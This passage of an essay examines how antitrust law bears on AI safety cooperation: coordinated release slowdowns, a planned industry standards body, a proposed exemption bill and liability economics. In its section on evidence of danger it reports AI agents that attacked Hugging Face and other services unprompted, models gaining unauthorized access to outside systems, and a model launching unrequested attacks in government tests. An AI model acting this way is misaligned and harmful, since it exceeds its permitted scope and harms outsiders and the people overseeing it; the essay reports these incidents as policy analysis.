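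In February 2025 the same court made some refusals of access easier to challenge. Google had refused to let an Italian company's app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for dashboards. The court held that when a dominant company has opened a platform to other businesses, it can be unlawful to refuse access even to a business that could survive without it. A developer that sells access to its model widely might fall under this rule if it ever became dominant. But the court accepted that a company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A developer relying on this exception would have to show a real danger, which would be harder if its own product already used the model.

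## Joint safety standards, agreed slowdowns and antitrust law

OpenAI could stop supplying Cursor because it made that decision alone. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to cut Cursor off, a court would have been much less likely to allow it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade" even between companies that are far from being monopolies.

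Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or divide a market, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Victims can recover three times their losses, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

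### What a slowdown has in common with a cartel

A cartel makes money by limiting supply. In the earlier example of two developers, each sells 4 billion units and earns $16 billion. If they agreed to sell 3 billion each, the price would rise by $2 a unit and each would earn $18 billion. The companies would gain $4 billion between them, and customers would lose $14 billion.

An agreement to release models more slowly also delays customers' access to them. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available to developers, but says a court could readily see it as a restriction of output, a classic example of what the Sherman Act was meant to stop.

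A slowdown could be profitable even if prices didn't rise. Suppose two developers each take in $50 billion a year and spend $10 billion on serving customers and $30 billion on research, leaving $10 billion in profit. Much of that research only stops the other company from getting ahead. If they agree to cut research spending by a third, and customers have no better alternative, each company's profit doubles to $20 billion while customers pay the same price for slower progress. Critics who suspect a cartel should probably worry more about this than about higher prices.

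Cartels tend to collapse because each member gains by cheating. In the first example, a developer that secretly sold 4.5 billion units while its partner stuck to 3 billion would earn $20.25 billion. Pacing agreements have the same weakness, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. But an evaluator who confirms that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace is useful whether the agreement is for safety or for profit. European chemical cartels, for example, paid a Swiss consulting firm, AC-Treuhand, to collect and check their sales figures.

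### What pacing is supposed to prevent

Defenders of pacing say it protects people who neither buy nor sell the models. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and three more months of safety work would remove a serious danger. The table shows what one of the developers earns.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
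| Developer waits | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release. Suppose that each early release does an expected $2 billion of damage to third parties. A developer that waited alone would give up $600 million to spare them that damage, and could hardly afford to do so with every model. If both wait, each gives up only $100 million and together they prevent an expected $4 billion of damage. Even if customers lose $500 million by getting the models late, the benefits of the agreement far exceed its costs.

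If the expected damage is only $100 million per model, an agreement with the same wording is a bad idea, because it costs $700 million and prevents $200 million of harm.

The companies' motives depend just as much on the numbers. In the table, a purely selfish developer would refuse to sign, because it earns less when both wait than when both release. But if waiting also saved each company $200 million in research, each would earn $1.1 billion and would sign whether or not there was any danger. A judge would need to know the companies' costs and the size of the risk, and the companies hold most of the evidence about both.

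American courts have not been receptive to safety as a defense in antitrust cases. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a trade association could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was bad for the public. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, public safety would therefore probably be a weak defense for developers that coordinate a delay, even under the rule of reason.

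Two cases against carmakers give judges and officials some reason to be suspicious of joint safety standards. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American manufacturers of using a joint program on pollution control to delay installing the equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, and fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Both arrangements looked like cooperation on a public problem. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak safety standard so that none of them had to compete with a more careful rival.

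### Who gains when others keep going

The examples so far assume that everyone who matters has signed. Suppose instead that three identical developers are already in the market, each selling 3 billion units and earning $9 billion. Two of them agree to cut back and act as one company. The third responds by selling more, and the market ends up like a duopoly, in which the pair and the outsider earn $16 billion each. Each member of the pair gets $8 billion, which is $1 billion less than without the agreement, while the outsider's profit rises by more than three quarters.

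The economists Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds published this result about mergers in 1983. In a market of five such companies, four would have to join just to break even. The result holds less well if the outsider's product is inferior, since fewer customers will switch to it. It also leaves out any savings on research. Still, it implies that a voluntary slowdown among three or four leaders is a poor way to build a moat.

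An agreed slowdown would also give competitors time to catch up. Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Developers that moved at half their usual speed for two years would lose one year of progress. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has testified that similar capabilities now appear abroad four to six months after American models have them. A competitor that far behind, moving at its usual speed, would catch up in eight to twelve months, or longer if it depends on copying the leaders.

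A company that wanted only profit would agree to slow down only if it could also restrain rivals outside the agreement. It might do this through a law, or through a private standard that customers, insurers or cloud providers insist on. The joint standards now under discussion deserve more antitrust scrutiny than the slowdown does.

### What the developers have agreed so far

Most of the existing arrangements concern testing and information, and few of them would slow anyone down.

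| Arrangement | Participants | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety research and information about threats | Operating since 2023 |
| Amodei's "democratic coordination" | Frontier developers in democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers, with US government backing | Industry-wide standards | Proposal |
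| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Founders Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Testing, incident reports, approval of auditors | Planned |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Auditors, board committees, internal controls | Signed, with the first deadline on 31 December |

The Forum is the oldest of these. Just Security notes that neither SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, nor any startup or smaller company is a member.

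Only Amodei's second step would directly limit output. He says pacing does not mean halting training, but he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need government support.

Hassabis made his proposal in July 2026, a month before he stopped running Google's AI work, though he remains chair of Google DeepMind. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he wanted a US-backed body, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulator. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

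Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and reported that the companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

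The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Their initial preference for federal oversight makes the private body look less like collusion.

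The body's membership is the most important open question. According to Li's summary, the body itself would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. It would not assess Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, but could later apply its standards to them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, because open-weight developers may have little say in writing the standards. Provos's objection to coverage thresholds would apply here too, and a challenger that caught up would have to follow rules written by its competitors.

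The list of possible leaders also raises a conflict of interest. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. The companies hadn't approached everyone on the list. The new body would set the qualifications for outside auditors, so if Barnes advised it, she would be helping to decide who may compete with METR.

### FINRA as a model

FINRA is a strange model for a body without government oversight, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has to approve its rules and hears appeals from its decisions. The law also requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

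Self-regulation has failed at times even with that supervision. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices for many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers had great influence in FINRA's predecessor, the self-regulator that owned Nasdaq. The SEC censured it in 1996 for failing to police them, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. The law gave the SEC the power to step in, but nobody would have the same power over the Standards Authority.

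### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should review compliance by then.

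These promises carry little antitrust risk, because each company hires its own auditor and none promises to sell less or delay releases. They also do little to keep challengers out, unless customers start to demand the same promises from companies that haven't signed. Meta signed even though its chief executive opposes industry-wide coordination, which suggests that the accord involves little of it.

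If the signatories went further and agreed on a slowdown, White House approval would not protect them from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and later argued in their defense that federal officials had encouraged it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of such a program could not make it legal, and that only Congress could do so.

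The accord has an even weaker British counterpart. On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, which executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to launch. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they were not designed to shape future regulation.

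### Standards that kept products out

Courts have long dealt with trade associations that kept out a product in the name of safety. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the maker of a gas heater said the American Gas Association had twice refused to give the heater its seal of approval. The company claimed that its heater was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the association used no objective tests, and that competitors had a say in the decision. Local gas companies belonged to the association and would not supply gas to unapproved heaters, so the refusal kept the product off the market. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

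In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because its officials had used its authority to injure a competitor, even though the society had gained nothing. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Its version included a time delay, and it had just won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer. An executive of that manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a letter asking the committee about time delays, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply that made them sound unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople then showed the reply to customers.

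*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes and many state and local governments copy. The company Indian Head proposed that the code approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers paid for 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where they defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which may well have been a fair concern, and they had broken none of the association's rules. They still lost the antitrust case, in which a jury put Indian Head's losses at $3.8 million and the court tripled that amount.

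The Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube* that private standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedure for setting them keeps out people with an interest in holding back rivals. An AI standards body could meet those conditions, but it would be harder if its three founders sold most of the products it judged.

The body could do the same damage as those associations without banning a model. Suppose insurers refused to cover a hospital that used a model the body had not approved. If a committee that included an OpenAI employee then ruled that a new kind of safeguard did not count, the challenger that had invented it would be in Hydrolevel's position.

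### Asking the government for the same thing

Companies have far more freedom when they ask the government to restrain their competitors. In the 1950s, railroads ran a publicity campaign against trucks, partly to stop states from raising the truck weight limits that Stigler studied. Their publicists placed material that seemed to come from independent groups, and Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have raised the state's limit. Truckers sued, and in *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Sherman Act did not apply to efforts to influence legislation, even if the railroads' only aim was to destroy a competitor.

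Four years later, *Pennington* extended the protection to efforts to lobby officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had urged the government to require companies that sold it coal to pay a higher minimum wage, which small mines could not afford. This lobbying was lawful, but the union and the large companies could still be sued over a private agreement to impose the same wages on small mines. Salop and Scheffman later used this dispute as an example of raising rivals' costs.

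Even if critics found a memo proving that Anthropic supported a testing law only to hurt its competitors, the lobbying would remain legal under antitrust law unless it was a sham, such as repeated baseless petitions meant only to tie a competitor up in proceedings. Their remedy would be to defeat the law in Congress. Companies that imposed identical tests through a private body would not have this protection. In *Allied Tube*, steel makers argued that the lobbying exemption covered them because so many governments adopted the electrical code, but the Court disagreed because the association that wrote the code was not a legislature.

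### What companies may share today

Developers can already cooperate on a good deal of safety work. Mondaq compares sharing reports of malicious use, model flaws, incidents and defensive techniques to sharing technical information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models that were already on sale. Felstead suspects that they left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

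Conversations about release dates, research budgets, capabilities or the pace of progress come much closer to breaching antitrust law, because developers compete on these things. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Musk's suggestion that developers test one another's models before release. This would raise the same concern, because a tester would learn what its competitor was about to sell.

The rules became less clear in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint projects a rule-of-reason test and limits damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output,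 so it would not cover a pause.

Meserole testified that the Forum's members had to be careful even when discussing how to spot distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Antitrust law has evidently not prevented all cooperation, since Anthropic said in February that it had shared with other developers what it learned about Chinese copying. Just Security doesn't cite any case in which an enforcer challenged this sort of sharing, and acknowledges that rivalry and personal dislikes may also keep the companies from cooperating. A company that doesn't want to help its competitors can use antitrust law as an excuse.

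### What the exemption bill would permit

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July. The sponsors of the matching House bill (U.S. House, 2026) include Obernolte and Trahan, who also wrote the FRONTIER Act. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

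Just Security lists six risks that the bill covers:

- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee a model or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
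- security weaknesses that create one of these dangers, or unauthorized access directed by one of the four countries

Developers could share information and help each other guard against these risks. They could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model, which is the controversial part. Because the list includes self-improving AI, the bill would cover much of what Amodei wants from his second step.

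A company sued by a competitor would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before coordinating a delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, or an agreement that was likely to make the danger worse, even if it was well meant. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, says price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal.

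The exemption may be nearly useless for pacing agreements because it requires safety to be their "exclusive purpose". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote Amodei's phrase about not "sacrificing commercial advantage" to the jury and ask whether safety was really the only purpose. Courts could avoid this problem by interpreting the requirement more loosely, but they would then exempt more agreements with mixed motives.

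### Whether developers need an exemption

An article in Just Security makes the best case for an antitrust exemption. If one developer limits a dangerous model to trusted partners but a competitor sells a similar model to everyone, Chinese companies can copy the competitor's. A coordinated limit might work, but it resembles a classic restriction of output. The article also notes that a recent executive order asked developers to give the government access to a new model 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to offer 90 days if the others did too, but they couldn't arrange this without antitrust risk.

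Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Even after the agencies' reassuring statement in 2014, companies worried about private lawsuits and state law, which federal guidance does not control. Congress passed an exemption for sharing information about cyber threats in 2015. The people making this argument drafted an earlier version of the AI proposal and advised on the current bill, so they are hardly neutral, but their point about private lawsuits is correct. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a company can warn competitors about a virus without selling any less software.

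The companies disagree about how much antitrust relief they need. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he didn't think the three leading companies needed a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express. Google supports the bill. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

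Antitrust officials from both parties are skeptical of an exemption. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, said existing law could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

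Khan's argument has some merit. If a developer expected to pay for the $2 billion of damage in the earlier example, it would wait even if its rival didn't, and nobody would need an agreement. But liability works only if the company can pay. A developer whose model helped start a pandemic would go bankrupt after covering a tiny fraction of the losses.

Some politicians object to any antitrust exemption. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reposts a Politico item in which Senator Josh Hawley opposed letting "three or four" of the most powerful companies in history collude. Senator Ted Cruz, like Sacks, told executives to stop if they feared they were about to destroy the world. If only one developer in the table above stopped, it would lose $600 million, and the danger from its rival's model would remain.

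Gomez of Cohere objected more specifically that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Von Thun similarly warned of a "safety cartel". Both objections apply even if the companies are sincere, since sincere people can also write rules that happen to suit their own products.

Ferguson's remark about moat-digging is only part of his view of the market. In August he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Customers have more to lose from a cartel when competition is fierce, but falling costs make a cartel harder to sustain because new companies can enter and undercut it.

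His agency is also investigating the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation concerns AI safety and began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei's request for a waiver could not have prompted it. The FTC enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law, and the known facts fit an inquiry into misleading safety claims at least as well as one into collusion.

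### Terms that would answer the critics

The old cases suggest most of the terms a fair standards body would need. It should be open to any developer willing to meet its duties, at a fee a startup can afford. Giving Cohere a vote would address some of Gomez's complaints. But *Allied Tube* shows that open membership alone can make things worse, because the richest companies can pay to enroll the most members. So the body should cap each company's votes and give seats to customers and independent researchers.

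The standards body should publish its standards and test methods, except details that would help an attacker. A developer that fails the tests should get written reasons and an appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. These rules would have let Radiant Burners challenge the tests and kept Hydrolevel's competitor from helping to write the ruling against Hydrolevel.

Government supervisors have to actually review decisions. North Carolina's dental board was an official state agency, but practicing dentists held most of its seats. It ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, after complaints from dentists that were mostly about these competitors' low prices rather than harm to customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no antitrust immunity because no disinterested state official supervised it. A federal agency that reviewed the Standards Authority's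 rules and refusals would help challengers more than giving an official a seat at the Authority's meetings.

In most safety work, developers can easily follow the usual advice not to discuss prices or release dates with competitors. They can warn a competitor about a jailbreak, for example, without knowing when that company will launch its next model. But an agreed delay is an agreement about release dates, so developers who agree to one cannot follow this advice completely.

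The companies could come close by agreeing only on a trigger. For example, they could agree to hold back any model that can carry out a particular cyberattack until it passes a particular test. Each developer would report its plans and results to an outside evaluator or a government agency, which would tell the others only whether someone had broken the rule. The agreement should expire after a year or so unless the Justice Department renews it. Alternatively, Congress could impose a waiting period, so the companies would not need to agree on anything.

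## The case for safeguards whatever they do to competition

Under antitrust law, an agreement is judged mainly by its effects on buyers and rivals, but the people with the most at stake in AI safety may be neither. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even if it weakens competition and enriches the company that asked for it. Similarly, DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs that protected everyone.

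### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to investigate the breach and repair the damage, although it had no part in OpenAI's test. A developer that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing such harm.

Courts can reduce the problem by making developers pay damages, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and each new model carries a 1-in-500 chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A $300 million precaution would halve that chance and spare society $1 billion in expected harm. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million, which gives it no financial reason to spend the $300 million.

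A challenger with $1 billion in assets has even less reason, because it would save only $1 million. If governments relied on liability alone, the company with the least to lose could undercut more careful ones. Victims would also have to prove which model contributed to their injuries, which may be impossible after a pandemic.

A government could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers couldn't cover the largest losses either. Owners of American nuclear reactors share the cost of an accident through a pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress limits their liability to about that amount. If every AI developer had to buy even $50 billion of cover, the premiums could keep a startup out of the market as effectively as a testing law.

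Amodei's November proposals would leave developers liable for damages even if they followed the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is sensible because it gives developers a reason to fix dangers that the rules miss. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes nearly the opposite. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. In return, the law would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) when customers misused their models.

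Ball's scheme would probably exclude fewer competitors than compulsory approval, since a developer that declined certification could stay in the market. But its protection from liability is worth most to a company with a lot to lose. If customer misuse were the only danger in the example, protection would be worth $100 million to the larger developer and $2 million to the challenger. If certification cost $10 million, only the larger developer would seek it, leaving uncertified the challenger that liability hardly deters.

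### Why a careful developer may lose customers

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers share a market that yields $10 billion in profit, and each decides whether to run a safety program that costs $1 billion. If only one skips the program, it releases better models sooner and takes $6.5 billion of the $10 billion. Each developer that skips the program adds $4 billion of expected harm to outsiders and expects to pay a tenth of that. The table shows what one developer earns, in billions of dollars.

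| | Rival runs the program | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the program | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Developer skips it | 6.1 | 4.6 |

As in the earlier example of delayed releases, each developer earns more by being less careful, whatever its rival does. If both skip the safety program, outsiders suffer $7.2 billion in uncompensated harm. A law requiring both to run it would cost each developer $600 million and prevent all of that harm.

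Now suppose courts could make the developers pay a larger share of the harm. A developer with a competitor saves $1 billion by skipping the program and gains or protects $1.5 billion of business, so it will run the program only if it expects to pay at least $2.5 billion, or 62.5% of the harm. A monopolist with an equally dangerous model has no business to lose to a rival, so it would run the program once it expected to pay 25%. At the original 10%, even the monopolist would skip the program, so removing competitors would not be enough to make a developer careful.

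Between 25% and 62.5%, both developers skip the program even though each would earn more if both ran it. At 40%, for example, each earns $3.4 billion instead of $4 billion. A selfish developer in this position would sincerely want a law that bound its competitor, and would want the competitor to stay in the market and obey it.

The example leaves out customers who prefer safer models. If there are enough of them, a careful developer could gain business, as Amodei hopes. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that other customers can't use to make a weapon. The worst externalities are mostly harms like the weapon, which a buyer has little reason to pay to prevent.

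### The evidence of danger

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of AI agents harming an outsider without anyone telling them to. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In separate incidents, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, and a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access.

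In these incidents, several developers lost control of agents during tests, but the harm was small. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. His forecast that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage assumes that future agents will behave just as badly.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has more controlled evidence. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase is worrying, though the test is better evidence about the underlying model than about the product customers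 received, which had its filters on.

The evidence on biology is older and less alarming. Provos cites a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work. Of those who could use frontier models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, though the models helped people get further on some intermediate steps.

If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four and five people. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025 and tested novices, so its results don't show how much a 2026 model would help a trained biologist. It is still the best direct test of the claim that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a capable bioweapons maker, and its results don't support that claim.

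### When a rule is worth what it does to competition

A rule that weakens competition is justified if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of complying plus the loss from weaker competition, and if no equally safe rule would exclude fewer competitors.

Suppose biological misuse of the next generation of models would cause $10 billion of expected harm, for example through a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A proposed law would prevent 80% of that harm by making every frontier developer build its own secure laboratory and test its models there before release. One challenger can't afford a laboratory and would give up. Alternatively, developers could use a shared laboratory that runs the same tests with the same pass mark and charges each in proportion to its revenue.

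| Billions of dollars | Own laboratory | Shared laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Cost of complying | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss from weaker competition | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Net benefit | 3.0 | 6.3 |

The first law does more good than harm, so it passes the first condition. It fails the second, because the shared laboratory is just as safe and keeps the challenger in the market. If an incumbent insisted on separate laboratories, it and its critics could both be right, since the law would save lives but also exclude a competitor for no good reason.

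The first condition depends heavily on how much the safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. If the law reduced it by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.8, it would avoid only $3 billion of harm and cost $5 billion. The shared laboratory would still be worth its $1.7 billion. Below 0.17 points, neither would be worth its cost to someone who cares only about the average outcome. Most people would pay somewhat more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, which is why they buy insurance.

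People can apply the second condition without agreeing on the risk. Those who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and those who put it at 0.05% should both prefer the shared laboratory to separate ones, because it gives the same protection at a lower cost. Comparing versions of a rule this way could settle much of the argument about moats.

The shared laboratory doesn't have to be exactly as safe as the separate ones to have the larger net benefit. If it missed a few more dangers and avoided only $7.5 billion of harm, its net benefit would still be $5.8 billion. The separate laboratories would cost an extra $3.3 billion to prevent another $500 million of harm.

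### Whether fewer developers would be safer

If competition rewards carelessness, a government might welcome a moat. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds risks in both competition and concentration. Rivals may rush out dangerous models and cut safety research to stay ahead, while a responsible monopolist could give society more time to prepare. A few developers are also easier to monitor than many.

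On the other hand, a monopolist can spend its extra profits on lobbying and on building more powerful models sooner, and it may be able to corner the supply of chips and researchers. If much of the economy runs on one model, an error in it can affect many industries at once. Vipra and Korinek therefore wanted governments to keep the market open to new competitors and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

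They assumed that the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, which was reasonable in September 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported "fierce competition" and counted 16 developers whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to push the market toward concentration later.

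The change makes the risks of a race more relevant to the present market and the risks of monopoly more speculative. But both papers analyze incentives, and neither measures how the number of developers affects the number of accidents. The case for a responsible monopolist also depends on the winner being responsible. In the safety program example, a monopolist that expected to pay for 10% of the harm skipped the program, just as competing developers did.

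Some opponents of safety rules go further and argue that concentration is the greater danger. Korinek and Vipra offer the strongest support for this view in discussing AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Whoever controlled such systems could gain unprecedented political as well as economic power. A society that let one company have this power to prevent accidents might no longer be able to regulate the company at all.

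This is a strong objection to rules that exclude competitors. The $3 billion loss in the laboratory example covers only ordinary commercial harm, so a real estimate should be higher if the rule would leave one or two companies in control. But the objection doesn't apply to all safeguards. A duty to report accidents or admit outside evaluators makes a powerful company easier to watch, and a government could impose it on five frontier developers as easily as on one. Korinek and Vipra also accept that governments may have to sacrifice some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. For example, they say free distribution of the most capable models could become too risky.

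### Rules that let the developer off

Opponents of rules on models often suggest regulating harmful uses instead. This would burden the hospital or startup that applies a model, but not the model's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule could make products less safe.

In one economic model, a developer first chooses how much to invest in a general-purpose AI system's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that makes medical software, then improves the system and sells it. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. Each improvement costs more than the last, so splitting the safety work costs less than having either company do it all.

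The rule sets a minimum level of safety. The results below come from the formulas for the simplest version of the model, in which the companies split the revenue equally. Profit here means only each company's share of the revenue from safety, minus its spending on safety.

| Required safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
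| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 for the developer, 0.60 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With no rule, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Requiring only the specialist to meet a minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if the developer does nothing, so it stops investing in safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply. A minimum for both companies avoids this. Each can then invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage, so safety and both companies' profits rise.

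Laufer and colleagues prove that, across a wide range of cost assumptions, at least one weak rule on the specialist will backfire, provided both companies would have invested in safety and performance without it. The model has only one developer and, in its main results, one specialist, so it can't show whether a rule would keep challengers out. It also assumes that buyers reward safety and that everyone obeys the rule, and it leaves out harm to third parties. A real developer that stopped investing in safety might lose its specialists to a competitor, which would make backfiring less likely.

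The result is still a good reason not to put all the duties on the companies that build on frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules on use are often more onerous than rules on models, and that they can also hurt developers by discouraging customers from adopting AI. They propose instead to regulate large developers as companies, the way American law regulates insurers. Such a rule could cover a developer's internal use of AI and its security practices without relying on a definition of a dangerous model that soon goes out of date. It would also leave most startups alone, although governments would still need a threshold for which developers count as large.

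### Controls that don't depend on the model

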